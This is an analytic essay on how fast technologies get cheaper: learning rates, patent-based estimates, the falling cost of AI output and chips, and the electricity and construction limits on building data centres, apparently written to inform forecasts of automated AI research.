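An assumption about how fast an input will improve is easier to judge against the record of other technologies. For example, a forecast that clinical trials will get 20% cheaper every year looks bold because few products have ever become cheaper that quickly. Expert opinion alone can be badly wrong. Farmer and Lafond note that, for several decades, forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by about a factor of three.

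### Measured prices

The best-known collection of price histories is the Performance Curve Database, which Béla Nagy and collaborators built at the Santa Fe Institute. Researchers filled it from whatever articles, government reports and market research they could find. Nagy and colleagues used 62 of its technologies, which they grouped as chemicals, hardware, energy and other. Each series had to include both price and production, keep the same unit throughout, and have no missing years.

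Bill Gates complained that computing has "spoiled and deeply confused" people about how common exponential improvement is. Nagy and colleagues found that ordinary goods such as beer also improve exponentially, but more slowly.

Farmer and Lafond's list of 66 technologies, most of them from the same database, shows how much more slowly most technologies improve. Prices fell fastest for DNA sequencing, at 57% a year, followed by hard disks, transistors, memory chips and laser diodes, with laser diodes falling by 30%. (These percentages are converted from the logarithmic rates in their table.) All five technologies store, transmit, process or read information. The next fastest, polyester fibre, fell in price by only 11% a year. The median fall was about 6%, the price of milk fell by 2%, and 13 technologies showed no reliable improvement.

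### Learning rates

Learning rates vary less than improvement rates. *Wright meets Markowitz* (Way, Lafond and colleagues, 2018) cites a 1984 survey by Dutton and Thomas that found the vast majority of learning rates lie between 5% and 40%. Minerals and fossil fuels mostly have learning rates near zero.

The two measures can rank the same technologies very differently. The table below converts figures from Lafond and colleagues into yearly percentages. The milk series tracks a measure of performance instead of a price.

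| Technology | Yearly fall in price | Learning rate | Yearly growth of cumulative production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard disks | 45% | 47% | 84% |
| Transistors | 39% | 44% | 79% |
| Solar panels | 11% | 23% | 37% |
| Phenol | 8% | 45% | 9% |
| Wind turbines | 4% | 5% | 43% |
| Aluminium | 2% | 13% | 10% |
| Milk | 2% | 83% | 0.7% |

Transistors and phenol, a chemical used to make plastics, have almost the same learning rate. But cumulative production of transistors doubled about every 14 months, while that of phenol took nearly eight years to double. Production of wind turbines grew quickly, but each doubling cut their price by only 5%.

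By Wright's law, a boom in demand caused by automated research would speed up improvement in an input like phenol far more than in one like wind turbines. But phenol's learning rate is uncertain because it depends on an estimate of how much producers had made before records began.

### Estimates from patents

Most technologies have no long price history. According to MIT News' *A comprehensive study of technological change*, an earlier MIT study had measured improvement in 30 fields, whose patents make up less than 15% of all US patents. Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, used patents to estimate improvement rates for the rest. They sorted almost all US patents into 1,757 fields, each covering one function and one body of scientific knowledge, and calculated how central each field's patents are in the patent citation network.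 They used the 30 measured fields to work out how centrality relates to improvement, then applied that relation to the other fields.

The estimated rates of improvement average 19% a year, but 83% of the fields are below 25% and more than 60% are below 12.5%. A few very fast fields pull up the average. In the published version, the estimates range from 2% for hair removal and wrinkle treatment to 216% for a type of information exchange system. Most of the fields that improve faster than computer chips are based on software. Having many patents is not a strong sign that a field improves quickly.

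These rates measure gains in performance, so comparing them with falls in price requires a conversion. If a device's price stays the same and its performance rises by 25% a year, the price of a fixed amount of performance falls by 20%. Converted this way, the estimates for inputs to research correspond to yearly price falls of about 30% for semiconductors, 12% for batteries, 8% for electric motors and 7% for pharmaceuticals.

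A comparison with measured prices suggests that the patent estimates are rough. The estimate for magnetic storage is an improvement of 19.5% a year, while the measured fall in hard disk storage prices implies 79%. The estimate for the field that covers work with enzymes and DNA is 5.6%, while the measured figure for sequencing is more than 130%. Some of the gap may arise because the patent fields are broader than the measured products and cover different years. Even so, relying on the patent estimate for sequencing would have meant mistaking one of the fastest-improving inputs to biology for a slow one.

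Every field also improves by the patent method's estimates, whereas a fifth of Farmer and Lafond's technologies showed no reliable improvement. Inventors may keep improving a technology while wages, materials or safety rules raise its price.

### Placing an input

One way to judge an input's improvement rate is to count how many of the technologies on Farmer and Lafond's list improved faster. If a laboratory chemical's real price fell by 3% a year, for example, about two thirds of them would have improved faster. The chemical's rate would be close to beer's, and it would still be improving faster than 13 technologies with no reliable trend.

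The price of AI output is falling faster than any rate in either dataset. It falls 13-fold a year, which is three times as fast as the price of DNA sequencing when measured in logarithms, which allow a fair comparison of compounding rates. Other technologies therefore provide little evidence about how long such a rate can last.

Comparison with other technologies suggests that the rate will be erratic. Farmer and Lafond found that the faster a technology improves, the more its price fluctuates around the trend. For a technology improving by 6% a year, a typical yearly deviation is about 7%. For one improving as fast as transistors, the price is typically above or below the trend by a factor of about 1.5.

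### Why some technologies improve slowly

Researchers have proposed several explanations for why some technologies improve more slowly than others. These can help us judge inputs that have little price history, because we can check which features they share with slow technologies.

**Interdependent parts.** McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, model innovation as trial and error on a product made of many parts. Each attempt has four steps:

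1. An engineer picks one part at random.
2. The engineer finds all the parts whose cost depends on it.
3. The engineer redesigns the whole group, and each part in it gets a new cost at random.
4. If the group's new total cost is lower, the new design replaces the old one. Otherwise nothing changes.

Suppose a part can be redesigned without affecting other parts, and each redesign is equally likely to produce any cost from zero up to the original one. Once the part costs 10% of the original, one redesign in ten lowers the cost further, and at 5%, one in twenty does. Each halving of the cost therefore requires doubling the total number of redesigns tried.

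Now suppose three parts have to change together. A redesign succeeds only if the three new costs add up to less than the old ones. When each part costs 10% of its original cost, about one attempt in 220 succeeds, and at 5% about one in 1,800. With three parts, each success takes eight times as many attempts once the cost has halved.

If the number of attempts grows in step with production, this process produces Wright's law. The exponent is

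α = 1/(γ · d)

Here d is the number of parts that have to change together, and γ measures how hard it is to find a cheaper version of a single part. In the examples above γ is 1, which gives a learning rate of 50% for independent parts, 21% for groups of three and 11% for groups of six. The total number of parts does not affect the long-run learning rate, so a product with a thousand independent parts eventually improves as steeply as one with ten, although it takes longer to reach that rate.

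In real products, some parts are more entangled than others. A part may belong to several groups that must change together, and it is most likely to improve through the smallest of them. The hardest part to improve is the one whose smallest group is the largest, and it determines how fast the whole product improves. McNerney and colleagues simulated a product with seven parts in which the hardest part could change only in a group of four, and the next hardest in a group of two. The long-run learning rate was 16%. It would have been 29% if the hardest part had been as easy to improve as the next hardest.

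As the other parts got cheaper, the hardest component came to account for most of the cost. The product's price then stayed flat for long periods and fell suddenly whenever an attempt to improve that component succeeded. A few years without progress may therefore be a poor guide to how fast such a technology improves in the long run.

McNerney and colleagues point out that a good engineer should do better than random search, and that engineers can also redesign a product so that its parts depend less on each other. They describe how to test their model on real products but didn't do so. The model does fit Koh and Magee's (2008) finding that information technologies improve faster than energy technologies. Koh and Magee explain this partly by how easily information technologies can be divided into modules that engineers can improve separately. But they also point to energy losses and limits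 on efficiency, which McNerney's model leaves out.

In 2020, Malhotra and Schmidt emphasised customisation and on-site work as reasons why some technologies improve slowly. A factory that makes the same panel every day can apply what it learns to the next day's production. A crew that fits cooling equipment into existing buildings faces a different layout, different local rules and often different colleagues on each job, so less of what it learned on the last one applies. Wind farms, where only the turbines have become cheaper, fit this explanation. Solar farms are a counterexample, because their other costs have fallen as fast as the cost of the panels. On-site work can evidently improve quickly, perhaps when crews repeat the same layout many times.

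**Unit size.** Wilson and colleagues argued in 2020 that small, repeatable units improve faster than large ones. A one-gigawatt nuclear reactor is a single unit. Matching its capacity takes 2.5 million 400-watt solar panels, or about 21 doublings of cumulative production. Manufacturers can also test a change on one batch of panels, while a reactor builder may wait years for the next chance to test one.

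Solar panels and nuclear power both came into use in the 1950s. Since then, the price of solar panels has fallen by a factor of more than 2,000, while the cost of nuclear electricity has risen two- or threefold. This is weaker evidence than it seems that smaller units improve faster, because reactors also involve more interdependent parts, more on-site work and stricter safety rules. Electric kitchen ranges are also small and mass-produced, but their price fell by only 2% a year.

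**Raw materials.** The real price of coal has fluctuated by about a factor of three over 150 years without any long-term trend. A product that contains such a material can't become cheaper than the material in it. Suppose a machine costs $100, of which $20 is for metal whose price never changes, and the cost of everything else falls by 20% a year. The machine's price falls by 16% in the first year but by only 7% in the tenth, and it never falls below $20. Manufacturers can lower this floor by using less metal or switching to a cheaper one.

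These explanations overlap, so it is hard to say how much each contributes. A data centre, for instance, is large, partly built on site and full of copper and steel, but its servers are small, standardised units.

### How far the comparison applies to research inputs

The measured datasets over-represent successful products. Lafond and colleagues say the database consists of experience curves that others had already published, and is not a representative sample. A product that never found a market is unlikely to have ten unbroken years of price and production data. The typical rate of 6% is therefore probably too high for an input picked at random.

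Unmeasured improvements in quality, like those in television sets, bias the estimates in the opposite direction. For an input whose quality changes little, such as aluminium, the bias towards successful products probably matters more.

About two thirds of the technologies on Farmer and Lafond's list are chemicals and metals, and most of the chemical data come from a book the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972. Production of many of these chemicals was growing by 10% a year or more at the time. We should not expect an input whose production is growing by 2% a year today to improve as fast as they did.

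Researchers have updated parts of the record, and the rates have changed little. The yearly falls that Baumgärtner and Farmer reported in 2026 for solar panels and wind turbines almost match those in the older data.

Services are the largest gap in the data. Farmer and Lafond's list covers chemicals, genomics, energy, hardware, consumer durables and food, but not clinical trials, building maintenance or teaching. DNA sequencing is the only laboratory technology on it, with 13 years of data. Anuraag Singh, the lead author of the patent study, told MIT News that researchers have "rarely, if ever" measured performance in software and clinical medicine, so the estimates for those fields depend on a relation found in other fields. The figure for pharmaceuticals also reflects inventions, while much of a trial's cost is for nurses, doctors and record-keeping, which hardly appear in patents.

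When an input is a service, its own price history is a better guide to its rate of improvement than its rank among manufactured goods. If it has no price history, the closest comparison is other labour-intensive services. In that case, Baumol's assumption of no improvement is a more sensible starting point than 6% a year, unless someone can name the part of the work that machines will take over.

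## Chips and the price of AI output

The price of AI output is falling much faster than the price of the computing power that produces it. By Epoch AI's figures, a given level of AI performance gets about 13 times cheaper each year, while the computing power that a dollar of AI chips buys grows about 1.5-fold and the combined computing power of the AI chips sold grows about 2.5-fold. Forecasts of automated research often merge these three rates. Cheaper output helps a company that wants more AI researchers, but the size of the experiments it can run depends mainly on what chips cost and how many it can get.

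### The cheapest way to reach a score

The 13-fold figure comes from Roodman (2026), *The plunging price of thought*. Roodman calculated the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill at different dates since 2023. The cost fell by about 47% a quarter on average, which compounds to about 13-fold a year. It fell 16- to 19-fold a year on the mathematics problems and 7- to 10-fold on the games.

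Roodman and Bye (2026) summarise the study in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* and give an example from GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science. In January 2025, an OpenAI model from the o3 series could score 75% for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question. The price fell 725-fold, or roughly 80-fold a year, which is much faster than the average.

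The cost in the example fell quickly because the score was new. The cost of a performance level falls 75-fold a year when a model first reaches that level, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that the early decline is faster because a company can charge a premium until competitors catch up. If the decline slows evenly between those two rates, a performance level gets about 350 times cheaper in its first two years and less than five times cheaper in the third. Applying the 13-fold average to a model that a research team already uses would therefore understate the early savings and overstate the later ones.

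Roodman and Bye also compare this pace with other technologies. They put it at four times the rate for DNA sequencing, six times the rate for compute, 18 times the rate for lithium batteries and 54 times the rate for electricity in the century up to 1973. These must be ratios of logarithmic rates. If the 13-fold yearly fall were divided by 54, electricity would have become four times more expensive every year. If the 92% yearly fall were divided by six, compute would have become 15% cheaper each year, less than half of Epoch AI's own figure for chips. The table converts the ratios into yearly falls in price.

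| Technology | AI's rate is faster by | Yearly fall in price | Time for the price to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI output | | 92% | 3 months |
| DNA sequencing | 4 times | 47% | 13 months |
| Compute | 6 times | 35% | 19 months |
| Lithium batteries | 18 times | 13% | 5 years |
| Electricity, up to 1973 | 54 times | 5% | 15 years |

The figure for DNA sequencing is lower than Farmer and Lafond's 57%, probably because the two series cover different years. A ratio of six understates the gap between AI output and compute. After five years at these rates, compute would be about 8 times cheaper and AI output about 370,000 times cheaper.

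### Algorithms, chips and competition

*The Price of Progress* estimates how much of the fall comes from better algorithms. It multiplies the number of tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) that each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price per token that any provider charged. Counting tokens is important because reasoning models can be cheap per token but use many of them. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the price of reaching a given score fell about 5-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 12-fold a year on AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems. The estimate for software engineering was also about 5-fold a year, but it rests on 13 data points and is compatible with no fall.

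The study then looks only at models whose developers publish the weights. Any company can host such a model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. The price of reaching a given score with these models fell by about 4.6-fold a year on both GPQA Diamond and AIME. Hardware got about 30% cheaper a year, which accounts for a factor of 1.4. The study attributes the remaining factor of about 3.2 to algorithms, which it defines broadly to include better training data and techniques for making small models imitate large ones.

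On a log scale, algorithms account for about 70% of the total fall in price on GPQA Diamond, chips for about 20%, and competition for the rest. On AIME, algorithms account for only about half and competition for more than a third. These shares are for the models with the best combinations of price and score. Across all open models, the price on GPQA Diamond fell only 1.2-fold a year, less than the gain from hardware alone.

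A company that automates AI research with its own models pays for the chips, and it doesn't benefit when other companies' profit margins fall. The cost of its automated researchers probably falls closer to 4.6-fold a year than 13-fold. At 4.6-fold, a given amount of thinking takes about a year and a half to become ten times cheaper, compared with less than a year at 13-fold.

Companies also rarely stay at one level of performance. *The Price of Progress* finds that the cost of running the best available model on a benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the best models were larger and reasoned for longer. A laboratory that always assigns its research to the newest model could therefore spend more on cognitive labour over time, even as every fixed level of performance gets cheaper.

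### Prices across the whole market

Other studies include every model on sale, even those that are poor value, and find that prices fell more slowly. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) used 21,024 list prices and a capability scale built from benchmark scores to estimate how the price per token changed for equally capable models. It fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with wide uncertainty. Half of the total change came in February and September 2025, when new models arrived. The estimated price did not fall from January to July 2026.

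*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) finds that prices fell by 71% a year, after weighting models by usage and adjusting for speed and for how much text a model can handle at once. The average price customers paid per token fell by only 17% a year, because they kept moving to better models.

| Study | What it prices | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|
| Roodman | Cheapest way to reach a benchmark score | 92% (13-fold) |
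| *The Price of Progress* | The same, for models with the best combinations of price and score | 80% to 90% (5- to 10-fold) |
| *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* | A token of given quality, weighted by use | 71% (3.4-fold) |
| Zhu | A token of given quality, all models on sale | 40% (1.7-fold) |

A research team that switches models whenever a cheaper one appears should expect a rate near the top of the table. A hospital or drug company that switches more slowly may see a rate nearer the bottom. Zhu's estimated rate is only slightly faster than the improvement in chips, so better algorithms would explain little of it.

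Benchmarks can also exaggerate how much cheaper AI is getting. If test questions leak into the training data, a small, cheap model can score higher than its ability warrants. Zhu found signs of this in six benchmarks. Removing those benchmarks roughly halved the estimated fall in price under two of three statistical methods, although the ranking of the models hardly changed. Roodman's figures may have the same weakness, since they also depend on scores.

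### Finished work

In a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, a reader called Mira objected that answering a benchmark question is only part of a real job. Someone also has to pay for retries, the software around the model, and a person to check the result.

*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring the expected cost of getting one correct solution, which includes the retries. If an attempt costs 10 cents and a quarter of attempts succeed, a correct solution costs 40 cents on average. If a person also has to check every attempt, at $2 each, the average rises to $8.40 for four attempts and four checks. Making the model ten times cheaper lowers this only to $8.04, but doubling its success rate lowers it to $4.20. For work like this, the benchmark price is a poor guide to the cost of the finished product, and reliability matters much more.

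There is little evidence on the price of completed tasks. Zhu tried to measure it and could not establish that it had fallen. But Zhu had only one measurement of how many tokens each model uses, from the summer of 2026, and had to assume that token use was the same in earlier months. The data also included only 14 of the 87 models that were the cheapest for their performance in Epoch AI's data. Zhu therefore says that the data cannot be used to test Epoch AI's result.

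How much this objection matters depends on who or what does the checking. A computer can check a mathematical proof cheaply, so the price of a finished proof can follow the price of AI output fairly closely. In AI research, checking an idea often means running an experiment, and the price of the experiment depends on chips.

### Subsidised prices

Nils Lehr, another reader of the same article, asked whether AI is cheap partly because investors cover the companies' losses. A constant subsidy would lower the price at every date without changing the rate of decline, so subsidies could explain some of the decline only if they had grown. Suppose AI companies covered their costs two years ago and now charge half of what their service costs. At Roodman's rate, the price has fallen 169-fold over those two years, so the cost would have fallen about 85-fold, or 9-fold a year. For subsidies to explain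 the whole decline, companies would now have to be charging less than 1% of their costs.

Subsidies could still explain a noticeable part of the fall in prices. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* reports that two popular models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash, launched at promotional prices that their makers later raised. But prices for open models also fell several-fold a year, which suggests that subsidies don't explain all of it, because companies that only host other developers' models have less reason to lose money on them for years. Large losses at AI companies are weaker evidence of subsidies than they appear, because a company can charge customers more than it costs to serve them and still lose money by spending heavily on research.

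### Chip performance per dollar

Epoch AI measures computing power per dollar by dividing the total computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter by what buyers paid, adjusted for inflation. From the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, it grew by about 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%, so a fixed amount of computing power got about 33% cheaper each year.

Growth was uneven. Performance per dollar rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation of chips. Using only the first and last quarters gives about 40% a year instead of 49%, but a longer comparison supports the higher figure. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 and has about 200 times the performance. That is 37 times the performance per dollar, or about 49% growth a year over nine years.

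The price of computing power depends on who is buying. A dollar spent on Google's TPU v6e buys about 2.5 times as much computing power as a dollar spent on Nvidia's GB300. Much of the gap arises because Epoch AI uses what Google pays its manufacturing partners for the TPU, but what customers pay Nvidia for the GB300, which includes Nvidia's large profit margin. An AI company can therefore make a large one-time gain by designing its own chips.

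These figures use the maximum speed on each chip's specification sheet, which few real programs reach. To write each new token, a model has to read large amounts of data from memory, and a fast processor often has to wait for that data. In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, Li (2026) therefore built an index of how well chips run AI models that includes memory and the connections between chips as well as raw speed. Using this index, Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

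If that gap persists, the number of automated researchers will grow faster than raw computing power. Training experiments may benefit less because training uses memory differently, and the index does not measure training. The supply of automated research labor could then grow faster than the capacity to run experiments, even if companies kept the same share of their chips on each.

### The supply of chips

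*New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing about 6-fold in 2023. Some of this growth comes from better chips and some from higher spending. Epoch AI's quarterly figures add up to about $120 billion spent on AI chips in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025, both in 2025 dollars. Buyers spent 63% more in 2025, and each dollar bought 91% more computing power. If spending stopped growing, sales of computing power would grow only as fast as the computing power each dollar buys.

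Higher spending on chips also requires more factories to make them. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, announced its first Arizona plant in May 2020 and started volume production there in late 2024. By then it planned to spend more than $65 billion on three plants in Arizona, or over $20 billion each. TSMC can build faster in Taiwan, but a new plant there still takes years to build, equip and tune. In the four and a half years between the Arizona announcement and volume production, a price that falls 4.6-fold a year would fall nearly 1,000-fold.

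AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips placed next to the processor, and almost all of it comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Epoch AI estimates that the total speed of the memory shipped with AI chips has grown 4- to 4.5-fold a year. Memory's share of the component cost of AI chips has still grown, to 63%. In January 2026 the market research firm TrendForce forecast that contract prices for ordinary memory chips would rise by 55% to 60% in one quarter, as manufacturers moved production towards AI servers.

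If the memory in AI chips became 50% more expensive, the chips' component cost would rise by almost a third. A chipmaker that kept its percentage margin would raise its prices by the same proportion, cancelling most of a year's improvement in performance per dollar. Epoch AI's series would not show this, because it ends in 2025 and uses a single price for most chips. The 49% trend may therefore overstate what buyers gained in 2026.

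Packaging is the step that joins the processor and its memory into one unit. A shortage of packaging capacity limited the supply of AI chips in 2023 and 2024, and TSMC responded by roughly doubling its packaging capacity each year. Packaging is easier to expand than chip production because it needs less demanding equipment, and some of it can go into existing buildings. A packaging shortage probably lasts a year or two, while a shortage of chip plants can last longer.

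Demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the world's capacity to produce them (Sevilla 2026, *Is a compute crunch coming?*). One company can avoid the shortage by outbidding others. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about 4-fold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. AI companies can't all raise their share, so a forecast for the whole field should use the growth of the world's supply.

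### Research effort behind Moore's law

Better chips also take research, and the amount needed has grown. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020) estimates the number of researchers behind Moore's original law, the two-year doubling of transistors, by dividing the industry's research spending by the wages of skilled workers. Keeping up the same pace took about 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s, so output per researcher fell by about 7% a year.

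The 18-fold increase in research covers more than 20 doublings, so each doubling took only about 14% more research than the one before. In Forethought's toy model, progress fizzles out only if that figure is above 100%. At 14%, chip progress would be far from fizzling out if AI did the research and every doubling in transistors doubled the number of AI researchers.

But the toy model assumes that each improvement reaches every AI researcher at once. A more efficient algorithm can do that, since the company only has to load new software onto the chips it owns. A better chip design doesn't improve chips already in use, so manufacturers have to make new ones, and sometimes they have to build a new plant first.

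Bloom and colleagues' measure also doesn't show how much of the research was thinking, because it divides total spending by wages and so counts the cost of test wafers and machines as if it were researchers' pay. If most of the 18-fold increase went to equipment, cheap AI researchers would help less than that figure implies. Engineers developing a new manufacturing process, for example, have to run wafers through real machines, and a batch can take months to finish.

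## Electricity and data-centre construction

Chips need electricity and a building to run in. The cost of providing both depends on some technologies that improve quickly and others that have barely improved in fifty years or have become more expensive.

Electricity got much cheaper for most of the twentieth century, but then the decline stopped. McNerney, Farmer and Trancik (2010), in *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future*, reconstructed the cost of generating a kilowatt-hour from coal in the United States, where coal supplied about half of all electricity. In 2006 dollars, the cost fell from about 30 cents in 1902 to 3.1 cents in 1970, or 3.3% a year. By 2006 it had risen to 4.9 cents. If it had kept falling at the earlier rate after 1970, it would have been about 0.9 cents.

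### Fast and slow parts of the power supply

Solar panels are among the fastest-improving parts of the power supply, with a learning rate of about 23%. Batteries are similar. Ziegler and Trancik estimated in 2021 that the price of lithium-ion cells fell by about 20% with each doubling of cumulative production.

Gas turbines improve more slowly. Grübler, Nakićenović and Victor estimated in 1999 that their cost fell by about 20% per doubling of cumulative installed capacity until the early 1960s and by about 10% after that. Large transformers probably improve more slowly still, because manufacturers build many of them to order and much of their cost is steel and copper.

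Nuclear plants have often become more expensive as builders gained experience. Grübler estimated in 2010 that France's last reactors cost more than three times as much per kilowatt as its first, although a single utility built 58 reactors to a few standard designs. Later official accounts showed a smaller increase. South Korea's costs, however, fell as it repeated its designs.

Power stations, grid lines and data centres all need construction workers. Goolsbee and Syverson found in 2023 that output per worker in US construction was about 40% lower in 2020 than in 1970. Official statistics may miss some improvements in quality, but the number of homes built per worker had not grown either.

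### How fuel sets a floor

McNerney and colleagues split the cost of a kilowatt-hour of coal power into three parts:

cost = operation and maintenance + (coal price + transport) / (energy density × efficiency) + (plant cost × yearly charge) / (capacity factor × 8,760)

The second part is fuel. Efficiency is the share of the coal's energy that the plant turns into electricity. The third part spreads the cost of building the plant over the electricity it generates. The capacity factor is the plant's actual output as a share of what it could generate at full power for all 8,760 hours of the year.

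Higher efficiency accounted for 55% of the fall in the cost of coal-fired electricity between 1902 and 1970, and higher capacity factors for 26%. The earliest plants turned less than 3% of the coal's energy into electricity. By the 1960s average efficiency was about a third, and it has hardly changed since. Raising it from 33% to 43% would cut fuel costs by only 23%.

Once efficiency stopped improving, fuel costs depended mainly on the price of coal, which has no long-term trend. McNerney and colleagues could not distinguish its movements from a random walk, in which each year's change is unpredictable. If fuel and plant each make up 45% of the 4.9 cents, close to their actual shares in 2006, halving the cost of building plants would lower the total to 3.8 cents, and halving it again would lower it to 3.2 cents. If plants were free, the total would still be 2.7 cents. That remaining cost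 can also rise, since higher coal prices alone increased the cost of coal power by 64% between 1968 and 1978.

The cost of building plants also stopped falling. It fell more than fivefold by 1970, then doubled by 1987. New pollution rules explain part of the increase, since sulphur scrubbers added about 15% to the cost of a plant. Plants also became smaller, construction took longer, and builders became less productive. McNerney and colleagues say researchers only partly understand the reversal. They add that a plant with pollution controls is a different product from one without them, so an experience curve fitted to the older plants could not have predicted the cost of the newer ones.

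They expect natural gas, the usual fuel for on-site power at data centres, to set a similar floor. The International Energy Agency reports in *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026) that war in the Middle East has disrupted gas markets and raised the cost of generating electricity in many regions. Solar power has no such floor because the panels use no fuel.

### If electricity doubled in price

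Electricity makes up about 7% of the annual cost of a one-gigawatt data centre, so doubling the price of electricity would raise that cost by about 7%, or $0.59 billion a year. The cost of AI output would rise by the same percentage if it is proportional to the cost of computing power. A company with a fixed budget would get about 6.5% less computing power.

For a company running its own models, the cost of a given level of AI performance falls about 4.6-fold a year, so a 7% increase in cost would cancel only about 16 days of progress. The price of electricity would have to rise more than 13-fold, to about $1.12 per kilowatt-hour, before a data centre spent as much on electricity as on everything else.

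Electricity prices matter more for old chips. Once a company has paid for its servers, electricity is most of the cost of running them, making up about two thirds of the $0.9 billion in yearly running costs that Epoch AI estimates. Expensive electricity could therefore lead companies to retire old chips sooner.

### Waiting for power

Delays can cost much more than expensive electricity. The waiting times for electrical equipment and grid connections in the table below come from *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (Spencer and Singh, 2026), a report for the IEA. Data-centre construction times come from Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, which tracks the largest sites.

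| Step | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Building one of the largest AI data centres | Under 2 years |
| Delivery of a transformer | 2 to 3 years |
| Delivery of a gas turbine | About 5 years |
| Connection to the grid | 5 to 10 years in many places |

Companies can build data centres quickly despite low productivity in construction by hiring more crews and working on several parts of the site at once, though this adds to the cost. They have much less control over the grid. According to the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*, projects totalling more than 2,500 gigawatts, including solar and wind farms, batteries and data centres, are waiting for a connection worldwide.

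Local opposition also causes delays. Spencer and Singh cite a count of 20 US data-centre projects, worth $98 billion, that opponents blocked or delayed in the second quarter of 2025.

Siemens Energy quotes a wait of three years or more for a gas turbine, as Penrod (2026) reports in *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimates six years, according to EconoTimes' *Data Center Developers Seek Used Turbines as Orders Outstrip Capacity* (2026). GE Vernova (2026) had orders and reservations for 122 gigawatts at the end of September. It shipped 5 gigawatts in the third quarter, and at that pace would need about six years to deliver them.

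Gas turbine prices have also risen. Ehsan (2026), in *AI Data Centers Have Driven Gas Turbine Prices Up 50%*, quotes GE Vernova's chief executive, Scott Strazik, as saying that the company's 2026 orders will cost about 50% more per kilowatt than its 2025 orders. If prices fell 10% with each doubling of cumulative production, reversing that increase would take nearly four doublings. Much of the increase is probably a shortage premium, though, which could disappear sooner if factories catch up with demand.

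Manufacturers are expanding slowly. Mitsubishi plans to double its turbine capacity (Penrod, 2026, *Mitsubishi's large-frame gas turbine backlog reaches 35 GW*). Siemens Energy plans to make 50% more transformers by 2030. In October 2025, Utility Dive reported that GE Vernova saw no reason yet to expand beyond 20 gigawatts a year.

Most of the demand for turbines comes from buyers other than data centres. US customers ordered roughly 54 gigawatts of turbines in 2025, and Spencer and Singh could link only about 10% of that directly to data centres. Data-centre developers can often outbid utilities because their chips are so expensive, but this only changes who gets the turbines.

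### A year of idle chips

If a company finishes a one-gigawatt data centre, fills it with chips and then waits a year for power, the capital charges for that year are about $5.8 billion for the servers and network equipment and $1.8 billion for the building, cooling and electrical systems. The total of $7.6 billion is as much as the company would lose by paying double for electricity for 13 years.

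Epoch AI's other estimate, of $44 billion per gigawatt with $30 billion of it for computing hardware, gives a cost of about $9 billion.

A company that expects the delay can avoid most of the $7.6 billion by ordering its chips later or installing them at a site that already has power, but it still gets its computing power late. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI's spending on compute has grown about 3-fold a year. If a company's computing power grew at that rate and all its new capacity arrived a year late, it would have a third of the computing power it planned. The loss would usually be smaller, because few delays affect every site at once. By comparison, doubling the price of electricity would reduce a company's computing power by about 6.5%.

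### On-site power and other workarounds

Some developers avoid the wait for a grid connection by generating power on site, usually from natural gas. *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026) reports 47 gigawatts of such projects planned or under way at US data centres. IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that developers have started clearing land or building for only about a fifth of the projects.

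An on-site plant has no grid to fall back on, so it needs spare turbines in case one fails. The IEA estimates that developers have to install 30% to 70% more capacity than the data centre needs. Using smaller turbines reduces the spare capacity needed, but they cost about $2,500 per kilowatt at 50 megawatts, compared with $1,450 at 300 megawatts. With either size, the turbines for a one-gigawatt site would cost roughly $3 billion. Spare turbines don't protect against a failure of the gas pipeline that feeds them all, so some sites also need stored fuel or diesel generators.

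AI's power demand is also hard for generators to match, because thousands of chips can start or stop work at the same moment. Spencer and Singh describe a training facility whose demand jumped from 6 to 30 megawatts in a quarter of a second. A gas turbine derived from a jet engine takes about five minutes to start and reach full power, so batteries have to meet the demand in the meantime.

Spencer and Singh estimate that on-site gas power in the United States costs $180 to $220 per megawatt-hour if each turbine is available 85% of the time. Grid power can cost as little as $60 in Texas and Louisiana. Compared with the average of $83 that Epoch AI uses, on-site power would add $0.7 billion to $1 billion a year to the cost of a one-gigawatt data centre, or 8% to 11% of the total. Avoiding one idle year would save enough to cover that premium for about 8 to 11 years, ignoring interest.

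On-site generation therefore makes financial sense if it saves a year, but it may not save that much time. A developer that orders new turbines today joins the same queue as the utilities, so some developers are buying used ones. On-site generation also needs permits and sometimes a new gas pipeline. The IEA doubts that it is a faster way to power data centres at scale. It expects on-site gas capacity to reach 15 to 27 gigawatts by 2030, enough to cover only 6% to 13% of the growth in US data-centre capacity.

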